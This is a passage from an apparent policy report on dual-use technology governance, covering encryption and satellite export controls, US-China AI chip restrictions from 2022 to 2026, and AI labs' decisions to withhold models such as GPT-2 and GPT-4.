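Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied five security agreements, including these two, and concluded that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification. They cite the American worry about trade secrets in 2001 as a warning, and expect governments to accept only as much openness about AI as they think the danger warrants. The Soviet violation shows that a ban without inspection can fail badly, but it is weaker evidence that inspection would have worked. The visits in the 1990s confirmed the cheating despite the false explanations, but defectors had told the experts where to look, and the visits could not establish whether the work had stopped.

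The strength of the comparison depends on what inspectors would have to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) focuses on AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because verification looks relatively manageable there.

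## Encryption and satellites: two American export controls that were relaxed

Unlike the rules on nuclear exports, two other American controls became much looser after companies complained that foreign competitors were taking their customers. The United States freed most encryption software in 2000 and eased the rules on commercial satellites in 2014. In both cases the companies argued that customers could buy comparable products from foreign suppliers, but this explains only part of why the controls were relaxed.

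### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros, can read it. After the Second World War, almost all its users were armed forces and governments, and the United States classed it as a munition, alongside weapons. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how civilians began using encryption in the 1970s. IBM developed the cipher that became the government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

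The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on encryption research, similar to the restricted-data rules for atomic energy. It got only a voluntary arrangement under which researchers could ask its opinion before publishing. Export licences proved far more useful to the agency. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want to build two versions of each product, so limits on exported encryption also weakened the encryption in products Americans could buy.

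The State Department licensed munitions one sale at a time, and the law gave no weight to whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The Commerce Department licensed goods with both civilian and military uses, and did consider whether they were available from foreign suppliers. Much of the fight over encryption, and later over satellites, was therefore about which department should issue the licences.

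In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick export approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits. The crudest way to break encryption is to try every key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys:

- A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A personal computer of 1992 could try them all in about a month.
- A 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has 2^56 possible values. That is 2^16, or 65,536, times as many, so the same computer would need about 5,500 years.

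An agency that could afford 65,536 such computers would still need only a month. DES therefore protected data well against a nosy competitor but much less well against a government. By the late 1990s customers wanted 128-bit keys, which no one could find by this kind of search.

Even 40-bit encryption was a nuisance to the NSA if enough people used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it can't select them by content if they are encrypted.

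### Clipper, key recovery and the Bernstein case

In 1993 the Clinton administration offered stronger encryption that the government could still read. The Clipper chip used 80-bit keys, which would take about 17 million times as long to search as DES keys. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each key, split into parts, and could use it to decrypt messages. Clipper became a federal standard, but few people bought it.

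The administration tried again in 1996. It moved most encryption licensing to the Commerce Department and let companies export products using the 56-bit DES cipher fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for much the same idea. The government was now using the threat of denying exports to influence how companies designed their products, since their foreign sales depended on it. The plan failed before the two years were up. In September 1998 the government relaxed the rules on 56-bit products, which many customers by then considered too weak.

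Meanwhile the government was losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code online without a licence, arguing that the First Amendment protects code as speech. He won in a district court in 1996 and in an appeals court in 1999. A larger panel of judges was due to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules first. It then persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the First Amendment protects code.

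The government had already refrained from controlling code printed on paper. MIT Press published the full code of PGP, an email encryption program, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and officials did not challenge the publication.

### Counting foreign products

The best-known evidence of foreign availability came from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), which found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used methods stronger than DES. The paper also repeated the story of Brokat, a German company that won half the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

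These figures count the products available, not sales. The researchers found products mainly through web searches, mailing lists and trade publications. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the work. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be weaker than advertised. But it also found that customers couldn't tell how strong a product's encryption was and sometimes chose the foreign one. An American company could therefore lose a sale to a product that was no harder for the NSA to break than its own.

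In 1999 a bill to ease encryption exports passed all five House committees with jurisdiction. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau point out that this avoided a statute that would have reduced the government's discretion, and that Gore, who was running for president, needed support in Silicon Valley. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules, but their account is supported by the fact that the administration gave way only after the committees had approved the bill.

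*Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2000) explains the rules of January 2000, which let companies sell any encryption product to private customers abroad without a licence, and widely available "retail" products to foreign governments as well. Most products still had to go through a one-time technical review.

That June the European Union ended its encryption controls on trade among its members and with close partners. The United States announced a matching change within weeks, and its Department of Commerce said that following the European rules would keep American industry competitive. This is unusually good evidence of one government responding to another's export policy, in this case by relaxing its own controls.

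The United States did not tighten encryption controls again after the attacks of September 2001, although a ratchet effect would have made tighter control likely after such a crisis. Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption, but he found no support in the administration or Congress and dropped the idea within weeks.

Some controls that helped the intelligence agencies remained. Officials could still review products before export and restrict many sales to foreign governments. They also kept tighter rules on equipment for protecting large communications networks, which were the main target of American interception. The armed forces stood to gain from looser controls because they wanted cheap commercial software with good encryption, and companies had little reason to make it if they couldn't export it.

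Foreign competition only partly explains the change. Even in 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce maintained that encryption controls could be very effective, because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. Diffie and Landau put more weight on the internet, which created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore, and on open-source software. If an open-source American program was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add the encryption themselves.

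### Satellites and the Chinese launch failures

In the satellite case, the government had a particular rival in mind, China. From 1988 it allowed American companies to launch their satellites on China's Long March rockets, which are closely related to Chinese ballistic missiles. Kan (2003) reports in *China*, a chronology written for Congress, that a Long March exploded in January 1995 and destroyed a satellite built by the American company Hughes, and that another destroyed a satellite built by Loral in February 1996.

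Insurers wanted someone outside China to check the Chinese explanation of the 1996 failure. Loral led a review committee, which agreed that a bad solder joint was to blame. The committee's secretary faxed its report to China after removing, according to Loral, all the sensitive material. After the 1995 failure, according to the Defense Department, Hughes had shown Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the forces on the rocket's nose cone. The State Department had not licensed either exchange. Loral later agreed to a fine of $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to one of $32 million.

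President Clinton had moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996. In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that prosecutors were investigating the two companies, and Congress voted that year to return licensing to State. Clinton reluctantly signed the law on 17 October 1998, ten weeks before the Cox Committee, the House inquiry into Chinese acquisition of American technology, approved its classified report. The change took effect in March 1999, and the public version of the report came out in May.

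A scandal about American companies, not a new Chinese weapon, prompted the law. Officials disagreed about how much the companies had helped China's missiles. The Cox Committee concluded that their advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable and would be useful for future missiles. The commander of American forces in the Pacific thought the improvement was only incremental. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed and thought help from other countries probably mattered more, but it believed the advice could improve Chinese missiles.

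The new law was also poorly targeted. Advice about rockets already required a State Department licence, and Hughes had given its advice the year before Clinton moved satellite licensing to the Commerce Department. Congress could have demanded better enforcement of the existing rule, but it reclassified every commercial satellite, and the related parts, as munitions.

### How much business American companies lost

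Satellites now came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which applied to each part wherever it went. The law firm Orrick's *Statute Authorizes Satellite Export Control Reform* (2013) explains that transferring a French-made satellite required an American licence if it contained an American transponder.

Several estimates suggest that American satellite manufacturers lost a large share of the market after 1999. Kan reports a 2001 industry study that counted orders. *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review, tracked the market for commercial communications satellites. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) measured manufacturing revenue. Breaking Defense quotes an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank.

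| Source | What it measured | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry study, in Kan | Orders for high-orbit commercial satellites, United States against Europe | 76% (1997) | 45% (2000) |
| The Space Review | Commercial communications satellites | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | World manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| CSIS, in Breaking Defense | "Space commerce" | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) |

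The order counts are small. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, California's manufacturers announced 13 orders in 2000, only three fewer than in 1998, while European orders rose from 6 to 16. The State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation.

Estimates of the money lost are even less certain. The Space Review put the loss since 1999 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. It counted at least six satellites that Chinese operators had ordered elsewhere, and added three to six other contracts for which, according to industry executives, American companies had not made competitive bids. The estimate assumes that American companies would otherwise have won all of this business.

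The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) used a Commerce Department survey that 995 exporters answered. About a third reported lost sales and chose a range for the amount. The bureau added up the low and high ends of these ranges to get a total of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. An earlier government survey had put losses at $588 million a year from 2003 to 2006. The manufacturers' trade association claimed losses of $20.8 billion for 1999 to 2009, as reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. That is more than three times as much per year as the earlier survey found.

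Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, disputes this entire account. Most of the studies stop around 2008, but by 2013 the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue had reached 69 percent, even though satellites were still under ITAR. The comparison with the late 1990s is also misleading. Companies record revenue in the year of launch, often three or more years after the sale, so much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 came from satellites sold while the State Department still controlled their export. The worst years for American manufacturers also coincided with the dot-com collapse, which bankrupted several of their customers.

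Hoffner's figures are strong evidence against the claim that the controls did permanent damage. William Reinsch, a former Commerce official, told Via Satellite in 2011 that the lost market share was "permanently lost", but the figures show that it had recovered by 2013. The controls may still have caused a temporary loss, and Hoffner accepts that the share might have been even higher without ITAR.

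### Satellites sold as free of American parts

From 2002, the French company Alcatel marketed satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts on the American munitions list. A buyer could launch one on a Chinese rocket without American permission. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to more than 20 percent in 2004, though the rise began before the label existed. Buyers with no plans to launch from China also avoided American suppliers. The Space Review reports that the Arab operator Arabsat left its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, for a European one in 2003, mainly because it feared licensing delays.

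The label turned out to be wrong. In August 2013 Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, said, according to SpaceNews, that American suppliers had been misclassifying parts since about 2000. One of them, Aeroflex, had shipped 100 custom chips to France for these satellites, some of which were launched from China. Thales Alenia Space had already abandoned the product line under pressure from the State Department. So the best-known foreign alternative depended partly on American components, and Washington could restrict it by enforcing its own rules.

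### The easing of 2013 and 2014

Only Congress could relax the satellite controls, because the 1998 law had taken that decision away from the president. Representative Dana Rohrabacher, one of the law's main backers, was already willing in December 2000 to consider looser rules for allies, but Congress did not act for another twelve years.

By then the security agencies were asking for the change. The Departments of Defense and State wrote in their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) that other countries sold equivalents of many ordinary commercial satellites, and that treating these as munitions brought no noticeable security benefit. Strict rules even reduced what the United States knew about foreign space programmes, because countries no longer had to explain what they wanted parts for if they avoided American ones. In January 2013 Congress gave the president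 back the power to reclassify satellites, and in 2014 control over exports of most commercial communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department.

The ban on sales to China stayed, and it covered foreign satellites with any American content. Hoffner thinks the reform was politically possible only because the ban stayed, and also credits shrinking military budgets and a growing commercial market. European competition had helped to loosen the rules for America's allies, but not for China, the rival that had prompted them.

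China responded by building its own industry. It developed a communications satellite and sold versions to Nigeria and Venezuela. Scherer (2026) describes a large Chinese manufacturing base for spacecraft and rockets, although Chinese companies still lack fully operational reusable rockets. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the American controls delayed China but could not stop it. Nobody knows how long the delay was, because we can't observe how China would have progressed without the controls.

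### When commercial competition defeats denial

American officials could treat Europe and China differently when they licensed satellites, because a large communications satellite cost $200 million to $500 million, five companies dominated the market, and each satellite needed specialised parts that officials could trace. They could not do this with encryption, because anyone could copy a program once it was on sale in Germany or free on a website. Exempting allies from the controls would soon have given everyone else access to the software too.

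Substitutes therefore weaken export controls most when they contain no component that the controlling government can still withhold. Foreign encryption was a real alternative in this sense, but "ITAR-free" satellites were less of an alternative than they appeared. CEPA's *H200*, an article from a Washington think tank, uses the satellite controls as a warning against restricting AI chips. But AI chips come from a few factories, which makes them more like satellite parts than like encryption, which is as easy to copy as an open-weight model.

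The exporters also needed political allies. Computer companies had the support of privacy campaigners, and most of their customers wanted better security. Satellite manufacturers were few, and the launch scandal had damaged their reputation. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996, and critics alleged that his donations had influenced Clinton's export decisions.

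In both cases the government kept the part of the control that its security agencies valued most, which was access to foreign communications networks for encryption and the embargo on China for satellites. Commercial pressure seems to work best on controls that those agencies have stopped defending or can give up in part. With only two cases, it is hard to tell whether the companies persuaded officials or succeeded because officials had already changed their minds.

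How quickly each control was relaxed depended heavily on who had the power to change it. The Clinton administration could rewrite the encryption rules itself, and did so four months after Gore's announcement. Satellite manufacturers needed Congress to pass a new statute, and their satellites stayed on the munitions list for fifteen years.

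## AI chips: American controls and Chinese replies, 2022 to 2026

The few factories that make advanced AI chips depend on American technology. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes most American export rules, has used that dependence against China. China has no comparable control over chips, but it dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and weapons makers need.

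| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | |
| August 2023 | | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium |
| October 2023 | Lowers the limits and covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | |
| December 2024 | Restricts fast memory and more equipment | Bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States |
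| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | |
| April 2025 | Restricts Nvidia's H20 chip | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| May 2025 | Abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | |
| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again | Resumes rare-earth licences; questions Nvidia about the H20 |
| September–October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | Greatly widens its rare-earth controls |
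| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule | Suspends the October controls and the 2024 ban |
| January 2026 | Begins to license the more powerful H200 | |
| November 2026 | Extends its suspension; restricts the renting of chips abroad | Extends its suspensions; threatens countermeasures |

### From the H100 to the H20

The October 2022 rules required a licence to send China advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and much chipmaking equipment. KPMG (2022) lists the uses that worried American officials, including weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance.

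These rules covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections to other chips. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2023 Chinese companies were training AI on the H800 without significant problems.

In October 2023, as CSET explains, BIS dropped the connection test and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, which gives the same TPP.

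BIS also wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large one, so it added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For data-centre chips, the thresholds quoted by Export Compliance Daily amount to three tests. A chip needs a licence if it has:

- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6; or
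- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20 to pass just under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, and its area of 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9. But TPP doesn't measure how quickly a chip reads its memory, and that speed matters a great deal when a finished language model generates text. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was more than 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at generating text.

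BIS had also seen Chinese organisations obtain chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new rules therefore covered more countries and applied to any company headquartered in China, wherever it took delivery. However, they did not clearly forbid Chinese companies from renting chips.

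### Memory, foundries and a worldwide licence

In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of more chipmaking equipment and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign companies that suppliers need a licence to serve. The memory rule did not cover memory already built into a chip that was legal to export, so Nvidia could still sell the H20.

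China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the same month. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the widening chip restrictions. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium but only 36 percent of its mined antimony, so American buyers were much more likely to find another source of antimony than of gallium.

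BIS issued two more rules in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One applied to foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports the controls, notes that foundries outside China had been making advanced chip parts for Chinese AI companies, sometimes illegally. Under the new rule, a foundry had to assume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company confirmed that it wasn't.

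The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. It also put the weights of some frontier models under export control for the first time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) reports that the rule offered access to buyers who accepted certain safety and security measures. The rule therefore included a small element of safety oversight, though it did not restrict what an American lab could release at home.

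The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, most of which was due to apply within days. Chip companies and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS took eighteen months to issue a replacement.

### The H20 and rare earths

In April 2025 the White House restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion. CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light to sell China its H20 chips* notes that in January the Chinese startup DeepSeek had renewed American worries about such sales.

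That same month, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric motors and guided weapons. China was mainly responding to President Trump's new tariffs, but its control soon helped to reverse the American one on Nvidia's H20 chip. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would license the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the change as part of wider trade talks. Wprost, a Polish magazine, reports that China agreed in return to resume rare-earth licences.

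Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Regulators summoned Nvidia in July over the chip's alleged security risks, and in September they told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. This was closer to state direction than to denial, because the government was telling its own companies what to buy. It could be selective about the H20 because Huawei's 910B had a TPP of 5,120, more than twice the H20's. Huawei's better 910C, at 12,032, still fell short of an H100 or H200, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*.

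### The exchange of autumn 2025

The Entity List named companies one by one, so a listed company could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September 2025 BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies held a combined stake of 50 percent or more. For example, the rule would cover a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another.

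China replied on 9 October with much broader rare-earth rules. Foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Officials would review sales for advanced chips and for AI with possible military uses case by case. The rules also contained their own 50 percent ownership test for foreign companies on China's blacklists. China restricted lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds as well, as reported in The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

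China's rules are, in form, the clearest reply in kind in the dispute, because they use methods that BIS had used against China for years. China's commerce ministry also complained about the recent American restrictions when it defended its own. But officials could hardly have written such detailed rules in the ten days after the Affiliates Rule, so that rule probably affected when China published them more than whether it wrote them.

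President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the two governments agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth rules, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). China also suspended its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony but kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on sales to the American military.

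The suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but both governments extended them for a short time. On 9 November, a day before the Affiliates Rule would have returned, BIS postponed it to 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule's text has not changed and that the rule will return unless BIS acts again. China extended its rare-earth suspension to the same date. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its minerals ban to 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

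The truce looks more like the repeated game modelled by Fudenberg and Koh, in which the threat of retaliation restrains both players, than like a security dilemma, in which further escalation would be expected. Each government still has a finished set of rules that it can bring back at a few weeks' notice.

### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and better memory. Under a rule of 13 January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to decide case by case. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the seller must show that:

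- the sale won't reduce the chip supply available to American customers;
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips' performance and security.

The laboratory tests the hardware, but nobody examines the AI that the buyer trains on it. The government also raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports.

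The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Officials approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee licensing data cited in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. These approvals don't show how many chips were delivered, particularly since Chinese officials also influence what companies buy.

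BIS now regulates more countries, companies and activities than it did in 2022, but it also licenses a chip at least as powerful as the H100, which it banned that year. This makes it hard to say that the chip controls have only tightened.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

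On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings.

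This licensing duty also covers chips already in place, whereas most end with the sale. A Malaysian data centre that bought its chips legally still needs a US licence to lease 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI lab. Operators who already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online retailers.

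BIS made three other changes at the same time:

- **Five more countries.** Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on its sales.
- **Foundries.** Chinese chip designers can no longer rely on an outside packaging company to confirm that a processor isn't an AI chip. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* reports that the two manufacturers paused some shipments, including phone chips, while they applied for licences.
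- **The AI Diffusion Rule.** BIS formally repealed it, including its control on model weights.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised companies that providing computing power was a service outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, which Congress has not passed. But BIS now maintains that some rentals have broken the law since 2023, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power.

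BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule centralises control because it extends American authority to data centres abroad and because officials above BIS decided its contents.

China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the two presidents' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. But two days later Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen, and China then extended its suspension of the minerals ban. An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thinks Chinese officials saw the rule as the work of one faction in Washington and wanted to keep Trump on their side. By early December, China had not responded with a similar measure.

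### Surprises, loopholes and bargains

Very few of the American measures followed a surprise from China. The best example is the H20 restriction, which came three months after DeepSeek's success, but the administration reversed it within another three months. Its link to DeepSeek also rests partly on timing. The H20 was an obvious gap in the 2023 rules, and supporters of the controls had reason to close it regardless of DeepSeek.

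Huawei surprised American officials in August 2023 with a phone that contained an advanced Chinese-made processor. That may have strengthened support for the October 2023 rules, but most of the changes addressed known ways around the earlier rules, such as the H800 chip. The release of ChatGPT, an American product, had also shown how capable AI was becoming. The 2022 rules seem to have come from a long-standing concern about China's military.

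BIS mostly tightened its rules to close loopholes, as with the foundry rule, the Affiliates Rule, the remote-access rule and much of what changed in 2023. Each restriction gave companies a reason to look for another legal way to trade, which BIS then closed. Control can keep growing this way without any new move by the rival government. American companies such as Nvidia contributed to the process at least as much as Chinese ones.

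Trade bargaining explains most of the relaxations, including the H20's return and the suspensions of November 2025. BIS gave a different reason for the H200 decision, saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

China's measures are easier to connect to specific American actions, but only some of those actions concerned chips. China imposed its minerals ban in December 2024 in response to chip controls, and its rare-earth licensing rules in April 2025 in response to tariffs. American officials restricted chips mostly to preserve a military and technological lead, whereas Chinese officials used minerals largely to make Washington change its policy, which they succeeded in doing in July 2025.

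### Megaspeed and the smuggling estimates

The remote-access rule also followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese customers. Malaysiakini's *Jensen back as Nvidia CEO* reports that an American official found boxes of unopened chips at one of these sites and suspected they were bound for China, though officials had no conclusive evidence at the time.

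Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. News reports said that American officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he assumed Jensen Huang had not known of the suspicion, according to VOA's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO as US probes alleged chip exports*. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened, and concluded that his return posed no risk to national security. That week, the government put Megaspeed and several related companies on the Entity List.

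Investigators have not established whether Megaspeed passed chips to China. One report says Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 and another says August, but Megaspeed's reported purchases continue to February 2026. If the company kept the chips outside China and rented them out, it may not have broken the rules as most lawyers then understood them.

The scandal resembles the one over satellites in 1998, when Congress tightened export rules after American companies came under suspicion. The newer scandal probably affected the timing of the remote-access rule more than its content, since the rule runs to 132 pages and lawyers had been expecting something like it for months.

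AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the best-known recent estimate of smuggling, SemiAnalysis's finding that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, or about as many as American officials approved for sale in six months. SemiAnalysis has also counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the remote-access rule. That suggests the rule is having a commercial effect, but it does not show how much computing power Chinese labs will lose.

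Large companies have also been involved in evasion. In February 2026 Applied Materials, a large American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for shipping machines to a blacklisted Chinese customer through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. The machines were worth about half that amount. By the time BIS catches a violation, the equipment may have been running in China for years.

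### The effect on Chinese AI

Supporters argue that the controls work when officials apply them promptly. The Institute for Progress attributes DeepSeek's success partly to American chips that the company bought legally because BIS was slow to restrict them. Bradford and colleagues emphasise DeepSeek's efficient engineering. Both explanations can be true, since a lab with good engineers but too few chips will still use all it can get.

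IFP also estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if it sold China no AI chips and nobody smuggled any. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, its advantage would fall below four to one. Trump declined to approve the B30A, but the first estimate's assumption of no smuggling is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's data.

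Continuing shortages are better evidence that the controls limit Chinese developers. In November 2026 ByteDance and Baidu were looking for other suppliers because they could not get enough Nvidia processors, and China's largest foundry was short of capacity. Chinese chips with specifications close to the H200's are of limited use to a lab that can't buy enough of them. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to respond to the remote-access rule by training models at home and running finished ones abroad. With chips scarce at home, they would then have to run fewer large training projects or rely more heavily on Huawei.

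Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other critics warn that restrictions give Huawei a protected market at home and push other countries towards Chinese technology. Nvidia has an interest in this argument, because it lost half its share of the Chinese market after the April 2025 restriction. The argument is still plausible, since developers write much of their software for a particular make of chip and find it hard to switch. According to Huang, more than 1.5 million developers in China use Nvidia's technology.

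The frequent reversals in American policy weaken both the strategy of depriving Chinese labs of computing power and the strategy of keeping them dependent on American chips. Periods of legal sales let the labs stockpile chips, and the labs will stay dependent only if they trust that the supply will last. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in July 2025, Zhang Guobin, who runs a Chinese electronics website, said that Chinese companies would keep developing their own chips because nobody could tell how long the sales would be allowed.

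## How AI labs restricted their own models and research

AI labs have often restricted their own models without a government order. They began withholding models well before the American chip rules of 2022, at first because they feared misuse rather than competitors.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It knew that other researchers could build the same model, and hoped mainly to give them time to discuss the consequences.

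OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November, and outside researchers studied the risks between releases. In one survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model's. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

Some other developers copied this staged release, including the company Hugging Face and a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. But by August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI ended the restriction completely after nine months, so it did not lead to lasting control.

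OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 lasted longer and had more to do with rivals. When it released the model in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was "simply a competitive environment". He expected safety to become an important reason later, as models grew more capable. Because OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, the secrecy protected its methods from other labs but kept no dangerous ability from the public. It also made the model harder for outside researchers to check.

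### Chinese-owned customers and distillation

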